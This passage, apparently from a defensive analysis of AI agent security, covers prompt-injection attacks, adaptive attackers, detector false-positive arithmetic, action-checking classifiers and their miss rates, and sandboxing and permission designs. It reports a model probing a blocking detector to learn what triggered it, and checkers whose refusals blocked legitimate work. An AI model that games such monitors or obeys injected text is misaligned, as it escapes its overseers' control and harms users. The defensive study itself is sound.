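The prompt injection tables in the Opus 5 card also omit how many of the users' own tasks the model completed. A model that ignored every document would get a perfect score. Hermon and colleagues found that the older Opus 4.6 ignored the inserted text in nearly a third of cases, so it is a real possibility that a model ignores documents, though the newer models may well do better.

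Comparisons between companies are even weaker. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in a single section, which reported tests of only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. OpenAI's GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, while on Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on even the most resistant GPT-5.6 model succeeded within 15 attempts 20% of the time. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, and a buyer who saw only one result would get quite a different impression of the model from a buyer who saw only the other.

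Even if the figures are right, they support using agents for high-stakes work only where the possible loss is limited. In the earlier example of an agent that reads suppliers' emails and can reach a customer database, the company would at least break even only if no more than 0.001% of attacks succeeded. Opus 5's best result, 0.2%, is 200 times that rate, though it is easily low enough for the version of the agent that could lose at most $500.

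An independent test could show whether the low success rates hold up. A government institute or another organisation that the developers don't pay would choose scenarios from real high-stakes work, such as approving invoices or changing live software, and keep them secret until the test began. Skilled people and automated attackers would then attack each company's newest model directly, adapting their methods as they learned, with prizes large enough to justify the effort. The organisers would publish the success rate for each scenario after one, ten, a hundred and a thousand attempts, along with the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed and how much harmless text it ignored. They would repeat the test for each new model, since the Mythos results suggest that resistance can fall from one release to the next. If attacks succeeded only very rarely in every scenario, even after a thousand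 attempts by people who had studied the model, buyers would have good reason to trust it with more. If attacks easily succeeded every time in a few scenarios, even against models with excellent averages, companies would need other protection for those tasks.

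## Detecting attacks before they do harm

Even a model that resists most attacks can fail often on a few tasks, so developers add detectors to catch attacks that get past the model. The best published results are impressive, but many detectors block a lot of legitimate work, and attackers usually succeed much more often when they adapt to the detector.

### Where a detector can sit

In the unread email example, a developer could try to detect the stranger's request for the tax documents at four points.

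If a detector flags incoming content as an attack, the software can drop the content, end the task or warn the model before any harm happens. But the detector can use only the text, so it will probably catch a crude command more easily than a malicious request that sounds routine.

A probe inside the model, like those Ye and colleagues built, could show whether the model was mistaking a stranger's text for the user's, however innocent the wording. The warning signs may be there even when the model is about to obey the injected text. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentVisor* that models can often recognise an injection when asked about it directly, yet still act on it while using tools.

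A detector that checks proposed actions compares each tool call with what the user asked for. If the user asked for a summary of unread email, the agent doesn't need to search for tax documents or write to an unknown address, so the detector can catch the attack without reading the email that contains it. Detection is harder when the user did ask the agent to forward something, because then only the recipient or the attachment may be wrong.

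The last option is to check the record afterwards, which at least lets the company warn the user, block the address and search other inboxes for the same message.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents receive a million tool results a day, and ten of them contain attacks. The company's detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless results. It will catch about ten attacks a day and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

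In general, the share of alarms that are real is

*πd* / [*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*]

where *π* is the share of results that are hostile, *d* is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and *f* is its false positive rate. When attacks are this rare, raising *d* from 99% to 100% makes almost no difference. For half of the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%. If 1% of results were hostile, on the other hand, the same detector would be right half the time.

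False positives also make counts of real attacks hard to interpret. Even if there were no attacks, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about the same share of prompts as Check Point did. But a constant false positive rate wouldn't explain the rise in Check Point's detections.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. If a person spends one minute reviewing each alarm, 10,000 alarms take about 167 hours, or a day's work for 21 people, to find ten attacks. If the software ends the task, thousands of users don't get their work done. If it only tells the agent to try another way, the delay may be a few seconds.

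A missed attack does no harm if the model resists it, but otherwise the harm is limited only by what the hijacked agent can do. If one alarm in 1,000 is real and every attack would succeed unless blocked, blocking is worthwhile when a successful attack costs more than about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. If the model resists 98% of attacks by itself, a successful attack has to cost about 50,000 times as much. That is $5,000 if a false alarm costs ten cents, and many business agents could easily lose that much. It is $500,000 if a false alarm costs $10 because the task is abandoned. A detector may therefore stop being worth using as models get better at resisting attacks.

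False alarms also encourage people to switch detectors off, and agents can work around the detectors. While monitoring its internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic found that after a false positive blocked a test version of the model, the model ran the detector on parts of its own work to find out what had triggered it. Such attempts to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored.

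### Filters on incoming text

Filters have done badly in tests that measure utility as well as security. Ying and colleagues tested a filter based on DeBERTa, a small language model, on the AgentDojo benchmark. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85% of its tasks without the filter and 40% with it.

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether any of seven defences could stop an adaptive attacker without this kind of damage. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write injections, with access only to the target's responses. Against a strong defence, nearly all early attempts fail, and ordinary training tends to settle on the few attacks that happened to work. When successes are rare, PISmith therefore rewards variety and gives each success more weight. The researchers trained the attacker on only 100 examples of one kind of task.

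The target was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The results are averages over 13 benchmarks of question answering, document search and work with long texts. The "fixed attack" combines several well-known tricks. Both attack columns show the success rate per attempt.

| Defence | Utility without attack | Fixed attack | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 85% | 92% |
| Repeating the user's request | 74% | 76% | 91% |
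| Warning the model | 73% | 83% | 92% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 49% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 82% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 89% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 52% |

PromptArmor and DataFilter try to remove the injected text, while the last three defences flag it. No defence kept utility high and attack success low. DataFilter and DataSentinel did the most to stop PISmith, but they also lost the most utility and still let about half of the attacks through. Yin and colleagues think aggressive defences lose utility because they block harmless text as well as hostile text.

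These results may make filters look worse than they are, for two reasons. The model behind the filters was very weak, and a stronger one would resist many of the attacks that got past them. Most of the tests also involved no tools, and an attack could count as successful just by adding an advertisement to an answer.

But the tests probably understate how much filters reduce utility in agent work. PIGuard reduced it by only two points here, mostly on code completion and on finding a passage in a long text, but by 35 points in *AutoDojo*'s agent tasks. An agent may read dozens of tool results in one task, and a single false alarm can ruin the task.

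### Detectors for jailbreaks

A jailbreak detector checks the user's request, the model's answer or both for forbidden content, such as help with making a weapon. It would not stop the stranger's email, which asks for nothing forbidden.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a well-known example. Developers write a "constitution", a list of rules for what is and isn't allowed. A language model then generates many examples of allowed and disallowed requests and answers, and the developers train the classifiers on them. When the rules change, they can generate new examples and retrain.

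Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5 and its successors. If one flags a request about a restricted subject such as offensive hacking, a less capable model usually answers instead. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It also said that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct detections as well as mistakes, and each session may contain many requests.

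Still, most of the affected users were probably harmless. Suppose the classifiers trigger in 4% of sessions, and one session in 10,000 is a serious attempt at misuse. Even if the classifiers catch every attempt, only one in 400 flagged sessions is a serious attempt. In biology, Anthropic accepted that it would block legitimate requests because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". That may be the right decision for society, but it means customers have legitimate requests blocked to prevent attacks that would mostly hurt other people.

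These classifiers also disrupt some kinds of work much more than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) reports that independent evaluators couldn't fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. Companies whose agents pay invoices may never notice the classifiers, but those whose agents do security or biology research may often get the weaker model, perhaps halfway through a task.

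### Checking the agent's actions

A detector that checks an agent's actions can work without reading the hostile text, so the attacker loses the most direct way to influence it. In *AgentVisor*, a second model receives the user's request, a short record of earlier tool calls and the proposed call, but not the web pages or emails the agent has read. It checks whether the agent's role permits the tool, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user specified. If a check fails, the agent receives an explanation and one chance to revise the call.

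Ying and colleagues report that AgentVisor cut attack success to 0.65% while reducing utility by only 1.45% on average. That is a far better balance of security and utility than the filters offer, but they tested only static attacks. Even with no defence, six of the seven attack styles succeeded less than 4% of the time on AgentDojo. AgentVisor runs the revised call without checking it again, which an adaptive attacker might be able to exploit.

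The action checker with the most published evidence is part of auto mode, which Anthropic built so that Claude Code would not have to keep asking users for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers. In the first, a detector that Anthropic calls a probe scans tool results for injections. If a result looks suspicious, the probe still passes it on but adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

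The second layer is a classifier that checks proposed actions, except low-risk ones such as reading files or editing the user's project. A language model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that is biased towards blocking. If that decision is to block, the model checks the action again with step-by-step reasoning. If it still decides to block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decision to the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

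The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results so that text injected into them can't reach the classifier, and removes the agent's explanations so that a hijacked agent can't persuade the classifier to allow its actions. But then the classifier can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job or invented it.

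Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removed about 95% of the false alarms, but roughly tripled the share of dangerous actions that got through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

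A false positive rate of 0.4% would still mean 4,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions. A task with 100 harmless actions would have about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. Anthropic says each false alarm usually leads to one retry, which makes them much easier to tolerate. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions, though some of those blocks were presumably correct.

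Anthropic has since improved the classifier. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. On attacks that Apollo had kept secret, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. In a separate test, auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, far more than human reviewers did.

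### What the safeguards add to the model

Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 show how much the probes add to the model's own resistance. The table compares the earlier results from 40 coding scenarios with the results when probes were used.

| Model | Successful attempts: no probes | With probes | Vulnerable scenarios: no probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 | 4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 | 15 |
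| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 | 5 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 | 11 |

The probes stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would have succeeded against the first three models, but hardly any of those that succeeded against Mythos 5. In computer use, they cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 0.54% to 0.25%, but the one vulnerable scenario remained vulnerable. So how much the same detector helps can vary greatly with the model or the kind of work.

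Auto mode, which runs both layers, did much better in the browser. With it on, attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios. The result for Opus 4.8 is better evidence for the safeguards, because that model was so easy to hijack without them. Auto mode cut the number of scenarios in which attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 81 to one.

These safeguards have improved quickly. When Anthropic tested its browser safeguards on Opus 4.5, the original set cut the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set cut it to 1.4%.

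A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs is weaker evidence, though its result looks just as good. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But the attackers had prepared their attacks against the older Opus 4.7, and the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without safeguards was only 0.09%. That is less than one success in 720 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The test is more informative about Auto-review, a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex, which cut attack success against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version.

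Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If attackers could beat a share *r* of all scenarios, the chance of seeing no successes in 129 independent scenarios would be (1 − *r*)^129, which is 5% when *r* is about 2.3%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, but a rate of 1% or 2% could still have produced this result.

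Even that assumes that the 129 scenarios are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, and that future attackers will be no better than those in the test. But Anthropic chose the scenarios. The attackers had refined their attacks against the model, and attackers who can also practise against auto mode might do better. In the earlier supplier example with the $200 million database, the company could tolerate an attack success rate of at most 0.001%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 300,000 independent trials with no successful attacks.

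**Why two layers may not be twice as good.** The chance that an attack gets past two detectors is

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. But if the second detector misses half of the attacks that the first missed, 5% get past both.

The layers of auto mode can fail together, although Anthropic designed them to fail separately and hiding tool results from the action classifier should help. The probe only warns the model, so an attack persuasive enough to make the model ignore the warning defeats both. This might be why the probes did so little for Mythos 5, though Anthropic doesn't give a reason. An attack that imitates a routine part of the user's task could also get past both the probe and the action classifier, because neither the text nor the action looks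 unusual.

When an agent delegates work to a helper agent, it creates another way for a failure to spread. The classifier that monitors the helper treats the main agent's instructions as the user's own, so if an injection has hijacked the main agent, the helper's harmful task looks authorised. Auto mode therefore also checks tasks when the main agent hands them out. It checks the helper's actions again when the helper returns its results, but this second check can only attach a warning.

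Anthropic doesn't present auto mode as sufficient for the most dangerous work. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### When the detector doesn't know the rule

An action checker can only enforce limits it knows about, and users often don't state their limits. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 routine jobs, such as cancelling tasks and deleting old files. In one job, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent should have deleted only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

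Across these jobs, the three products' checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the correct limits and blocked 10% to 37% of the actions within them. They blocked both kinds of action at such similar rates that the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that the checkers could distinguish between the two.

This result is less damning than it sounds, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared nowhere in the request or the earlier tool results, so the checkers' verdicts on them were guesses. A careful human assistant might have asked whether those actions were allowed.

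Using a more powerful model, Opus 5.5, in Claude Code's checker didn't solve the problem. The checker missed one of 24 forbidden actions instead of 10, but only because Opus 5.5 refused to answer whenever the checker reached its reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of AgentDojo tasks, the number of legitimate actions blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

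Those AgentDojo tasks contained prompt injections, but none of the agents proposed a forbidden action in the original runs. The checkers therefore had no successful attacks to stop, yet Claude Code's checker blocked about 12% of legitimate actions, Qwen Code's blocked 13% and Codex's blocked 0.7%. Anthropic's false positive rate of 0.4% comes from its own staff's everyday coding, much of which is probably easier to judge. A company whose agents make payments or send messages should measure the false positive rate on its own tasks.

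Stating the limits did help. Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request saying, for example, that the agent could delete only files that belonged to a named person and project. When the checkers judged the same actions again, their miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they blocked no more than 3% of legitimate actions. When the agents repeated all the jobs with the added sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions. Ordinary code can also often enforce rules this exact without having to detect an attack.

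## Restricting what an agent reads and who instructs it

A company can limit what its agent reads and who can instruct it, rather than rely on a detector to recognise attacks. The strictest limits keep out almost everything strangers write, but they also rule out much of the work companies want agents to do.

### Trusted sources and approved sites

Under the strictest rule, an agent reads only what the company's own staff and systems wrote, or documents with a digital signature from a known partner. A signature lets software check who signed a document and whether anyone has changed it since. This rule keeps out hostile web pages and strangers' emails, but not text from a dishonest employee or a hacked partner account. Outside text also often gets into internal documents, such as when an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a support ticket. A signature on the ticket proves who filed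 it, but the complaint may still contain an injection.

Code has to enforce the rule, because models are bad at judging who wrote something. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which hostile text poses as trusted data instead of as an instruction. In one, the body of an email imitated the mail tool's format for listing messages, and both ChatGPT and Claude named the wrong person as the sender. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that an email agent could be limited to processing messages from trusted senders. That works only if software checks the sender before the model sees the message.

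A looser rule limits the agent to a list of approved websites. It would have blocked both search-ranking campaigns that Zscaler found. But strangers can post comments on an approved site. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, planted an injection in one review of a product that a shopping agent would otherwise have chosen. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, chose a different product 31.7% of the time. A company could let the agent read only the product description and not the reviews, but then the agent wouldn't know what buyers thought.

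A list of approved websites also doesn't cover everything an agent reads. OpenAI points out that hostile text can arrive in attachments, calendar invites and shared documents. And a list rules out any task where nobody knows the right source in advance, such as finding a new supplier.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers use a much looser filter that lets agents automatically open only links that are already publicly indexed. This stops a hijacked agent from sending out stolen data in a made-up web address, but attackers can get their own pages indexed. Developers also keep directories of vetted tools, which seems worthwhile because the OpenClaw worm succeeded most often when it arrived in an add-on from a public marketplace.

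### Forms instead of free text

A supplier who emails an invoice can write anything in it, including instructions to the agent. If the supplier instead has to fill in a form with an order number, an amount and a due date, code can reject any entry that isn't a number or a date, so the supplier can't include instructions. The supplier can still enter the wrong amount, so the form stops injection but not ordinary fraud. Adding even one comment box that the agent reads makes injection possible again.

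Forms suit tasks where the company knows in advance what people need to tell it, but not complaints, legal letters or research. Outsiders also have to fill them in, and a company can demand that of its suppliers but not of everyone who publishes on the web.

### Removing or marking instructions

If the agent has to read free text, software can first remove the parts that look like instructions and keep the rest. There are several ways to do this:

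- *SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules and no model. Among other things, it removes text that imitates a user's message, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's bank account has changed. One rule looks for the injection template of a particular benchmark, so a good score on that benchmark wouldn't show much about attacks with other wording.
- SIC, a defence described in *No More, No Less* (2026), has a model rewrite every tool result without its instructions. To check the rewriter, the software first adds a harmless instruction of its own. If that instruction survives, the agent stops, because an attack may have compromised the rewriter.
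- Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, compare each sentence with the user's request and with the other sentences, and remove those that don't fit. They report that this cut attack success to nearly zero. An attack that stays close to the user's topic would presumably be harder to separate.
- *CommandSans* (2025) removes the individual words that belong to an instruction. On one benchmark with GPT-4o, it cut attack success from 8.6% to 4.3% for plain attacks and from 3.5% to 1.1% for more forceful ones. By the earlier break-even condition, halving the success rate only doubles the loss that a company can tolerate.

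Removing attacks can damage useful text. Choi and colleagues tested a filter that strips the punctuation their attacks depend on. On simulated web pages, the filter cut the attacks' success rate from 33–100%, depending on the model, to 0–27%. But it also cut the share of ordinary questions that the models answered correctly from 98–100% to 67–81%, because web addresses and file paths use the same punctuation. *SPILLWAY*'s rule about bank accounts would also remove a genuine notice from a supplier who had changed banks. Removing instructions also defeats the purpose of some tasks, such as following a setup guide.

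Marking is the loosest restriction. The software labels untrusted text as data but leaves it intact, so no tasks are ruled out. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, an older model, Wang and colleagues found that putting delimiters around the text added almost no delay and barely reduced utility, but added very little security. Nasr and colleagues' search for attacks nearly always beat Spotlighting, a more careful form of marking. Labels seem to help much more when developers have built the model to use them, as with Shilov and colleagues' attention gates.

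Labels that attackers can't predict also help. Choi and colleagues had software add a random code to the name of each data field, such as the sender of an email, so that an attacker couldn't convincingly imitate the field. On AgentDojo tasks with GPT-5.2, this cut the success rate of their attacks from 49.1% to 28.7% and lowered utility from 86.5% to 83.3%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list, such as an extra transaction in a history the agent was adding up. The agent counted the item even though its code was wrong.

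### The quarantined reader

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the agent into two models. The privileged model has tools but never sees untrusted text, which a quarantined model without tools reads instead. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

Suppose the user again asks for a summary of their unread email. The privileged model receives only this request. It tells the controller to fetch the messages, and the controller stores them under a name without showing them to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of the text stored under that name. The quarantined model reads the messages, including the stranger's request for the tax documents, and writes the summary. The controller stores the summary under a second name and displays it to the user. The stranger may well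 hijack the quarantined model, but that model can't search the tax folder or send email.

The summary is still free text, written by a model that the stranger may control, so it could leave out an important message or persuade the user to paste private information into a hostile website. Willison was aware of this problem and called his own design "pretty bad". The design is complicated to build, makes the assistant less pleasant to use, and stops protecting the user if a single mistake leaks untrusted text to the privileged model.

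Free text is even more dangerous if the agent sends it to someone. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of agent defences, gives an example in which the quarantined model drafts a reply to an email. An injection makes the model quote private notes in the draft, and the agent sends the reply as planned. The attack adds no tool call, so the separation between the models doesn't stop it.

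**Typed values.** The privileged model sometimes needs information from the untrusted text, such as the date of a meeting it has to put in the calendar. Willison allowed one exception, letting the quarantined model pass on a category from a fixed list, because code can check that the answer is on the list. Jacob and colleagues extended this to numbers and yes-or-no answers, and limited how many values the quarantined model can return, since a long enough series could spell out a message. They built three agents this way and attacked each with a fixed injection.

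| Agent | Utility: undefended | Typed values | Attack success: undefended | Typed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling by email (GPT-4o) | 90% | 91% | 63% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45% | 98.9% | 0% |

The scheduling agent performed as well as it did without the defense, because a list of time slots contains nearly everything it needs from the other person's email. For shopping, the reader gave each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was. This didn't reduce performance either, but the undefended agent already failed so often that performance had little room to fall. The bug-fixing agent received file numbers, line numbers and a category of bug instead of the written report, and it fixed about a third fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues think this is because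 the wording of a report often matters to the repair.

The 98.9% is surprising because GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all ordinary injections in Choi and colleagues' tests, even with no added defence. The likely reason is that the user had told the agent to act on the bug report, and the injection asked only for an extra file, which looked harmless. A quarantined reader may therefore be most useful in tasks that require the agent to do what a stranger's text asks, since training helps least there.

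The zeros cover only injected instructions, because Jacob and colleagues left false information out of their definition of an attack. When the AgentDojo agent pays a bill from a file, a quarantined reader can return the payee's account number as a plain number, but it can also return an attacker's account number, which is valid in the same format. Choi and colleagues found that a quarantined reader cut the success rate of their data attacks from 49.1% to 25%, but the reader still often returned the attacker's values.

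A developer can limit this danger by choosing types with few possible values. If the reader answers three yes-or-no questions, it can return only eight different sets of answers, and the developer can check that none of them leads to serious harm. A wrong time slot would be a nuisance, but a wrong account number could lose the whole payment. Agents that handle values like account numbers therefore also need controls on where those values may go, as in Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Willison credits with fixing a flaw in his design.

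### Which work can bear which restriction

Judging from these results, different kinds of work can bear very different restrictions:

| Restriction | Internal documents | Open web research | Customer email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal or signed sources only | Fits well | Impossible | Impossible |
| Approved sites or senders | Fits well | Misses unfamiliar sources | Known customers only |
| Fixed forms | Records, but not reports | Rarely available | Routine requests |
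| Removing instructions | Damages manuals and procedures | Usable, with some loss | Removes requests the agent needs |
| Marking untrusted text | Fits, but weak alone | Fits, but weak alone | Fits, but weak alone |
| Quarantined reader with typed values | Useful for pasted outside text | Facts and figures, but not explanations | Sorting and routine requests |

An agent can probably handle customer email under tighter restrictions than it first seems. A quarantined reader could sort each message into a category such as refund, change of address or complaint. The software could then answer routine requests with a link to a form and pass the other messages to a person. At worst, a hostile email would end up in the wrong category. The company would save less than it hoped, by an amount that depends on how many messages are routine.

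Open web research is the hardest case because the agent has to read and explain unfamiliar pages to be useful. Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of 41 published defences could not support tasks where the agent's next step depends on what it has just read. But a research agent often needs neither private data nor the power to change anything, so a company can let it read widely if it withholds both.

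### Restricting who can use the model

Restricting input to guard against jailbreaks means restricting who can use the agent. This is easy for a company whose agent serves only its own staff. A shop can require customers to log in, but it can't reasonably check their identity documents before answering questions about its products.

AI companies ask for identification before giving people access to their most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Vetted users can get the same abilities with fewer blocks. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for instance, are the same underlying model, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber models only to vetted researchers, government partners and companies,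 according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access:

| Level | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red team | Organisations only | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialised | Organisations testing critical systems | 25 | None |

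Individual applicants need government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want either of the higher levels must confirm that they run background checks. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level together with the US government, and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time.

Vetting users makes bans more effective, though it doesn't make the model harder to jailbreak. If an attacker needs *N* attempts to find a jailbreak, and the company bans an account after *b* attempts on average, the attacker needs about *N*/*b* accounts. With invented figures of 1,000 attempts and a ban after 20, that is 50 accounts. These may cost very little if each requires only an email address, but they are much harder to get if each requires a different person's passport and face.

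A rate limit slows an attacker's search. At 50 attempts a day, 1,000 attempts on one account would take 20 days, which gives the company more time to notice. But a single agent task can involve hundreds of tool calls, so a limit low enough to hinder attackers may also hinder ordinary customers. A mistaken ban could also stop all of a customer's agents at once if they share an account.

Vetting shuts out many people with good reasons to use these models. Individuals can't get the level that covers offensive testing, even if they do it professionally. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Companies can't yet use the programme for products that let customers prompt the model directly.

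These exclusions also hold back defenders. The roughly 50 organisations that first had access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software flaws within about two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Defenders outside the group had to look for flaws without the model. Anthropic then gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, and opened general applications in October 2026.

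**Privacy.** LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for unfiltered models. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. This data could help it catch attacks split into small, legitimate requests, like the one by Trajectory Labs. But the data may also describe unfixed flaws in a customer's systems, so some customers will hesitate to hand it over. Anthropic exempts some customers that already had an agreement not to store data, and plans to let others keep the data on infrastructure they control.

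None of this protects a vetted user from prompt injection. AI Now's attack on coding agents came from whoever wrote the software being inspected, and security teams inspect strangers' software every day. So a vetted team whose agent has fewer safeguards still has to limit what the agent can do if that software hijacks it.

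## Limiting what an agent can do

Ordinary code runs an agent's tools, and that code can block any payment to an account that isn't in the company's supplier register. The payment then fails even if a hostile email has led the model to attempt it. Training and detection only make a bad action less likely. Showing that a safeguard like auto mode misses at most 0.001% of attacks would take about 300,000 trials, but a programmer can check the supplier rule by reading it.

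The guarantee covers only the actions that the rule describes. It holds only if the rule is right, the code has no bugs and the agent can't change the rule or the code. The OpenClaw worm took hold by getting agents to rewrite their own settings, so a limit offers little protection if it's stored in a file the agent can edit.

### Access, sandboxes and caps

The simplest way to apply least privilege is to remove tools. The Frontier Model Forum describes finer controls that developers already offer. Users can permit a tool for one task only, or grant one-time access to a sensitive item. Some agents have a "logged out" mode, in which they act without the user's credentials, so a hijacked agent can't get into the user's accounts.

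A sandbox contains only the files and connections the task needs. An injection that does little damage inside a tight sandbox could expose stored passwords if the same agent had access to the user's whole computer. Blocking outbound traffic, except to a short list of destinations, also makes it much harder to send stolen data out through web addresses and images. But data can still leak through an allowed destination. For example, an agent with permission to publish to a public code repository can post a secret there.

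With spending caps, the worst possible loss also depends on how often staff check the account. Suppose an agent can spend at most $2,000 a day, and staff check the account every weekday morning. An attacker who starts after Friday's check can take $6,000 before Monday's. The company can calculate this figure without knowing how often attacks succeed.

Companies can also make actions reversible. Deleted files can stay in a bin for a month, and a payment can wait a day before it leaves the bank. This makes a high-stakes action fairly harmless if somebody notices the problem in time. It doesn't help with leaked data, because a leak can't be undone.

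### Rules that change with the task

A permanent set of permissions has to cover everything the agent may ever need, which is far more than it needs for any one task. An early solution, called a tool filter, uses a model at the start to identify the tools the task requires, then removes the rest. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also sets rules for the details of each call, such as who may receive a message. A language model writes these rules from the user's request and revises them as the task goes on.

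In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list requires the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The rule-writing model therefore drafts new rules that would allow reading email and posting to Slack. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old rules with the new ones. Because the new rules allow more, they need approval.

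The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and the rules narrow so that it can post only to that name. Narrowing needs no approval. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, but no rule allows it to send email, so the code blocks the attempt. If the email also fools the rule-writing model into proposing such a rule, the solver detects that the proposal would allow more, and someone can refuse it. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink:

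*A*(*P*₁) ⊇ *A*(*P*₂) ⊇ *A*(*P*₃) ⊇ …

Here *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are the successive sets of rules, and *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the rules *P* allow.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing utility. The software approved every expansion automatically in that test, which removes the guarantee. The result therefore shows what the rules achieve with a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions. *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attacks succeeded somewhat more often against Progent, 0.5% to 7.7% of the time across five models, and Progent lowered those models' utility by 3.5 to 10.6 points.

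A company can also set fixed rules that the task rules can't override, such as a ban on payments abroad. I would trust these more than the generated task rules, since nobody has to judge them in the middle of a task.

### Fixing the plan before reading

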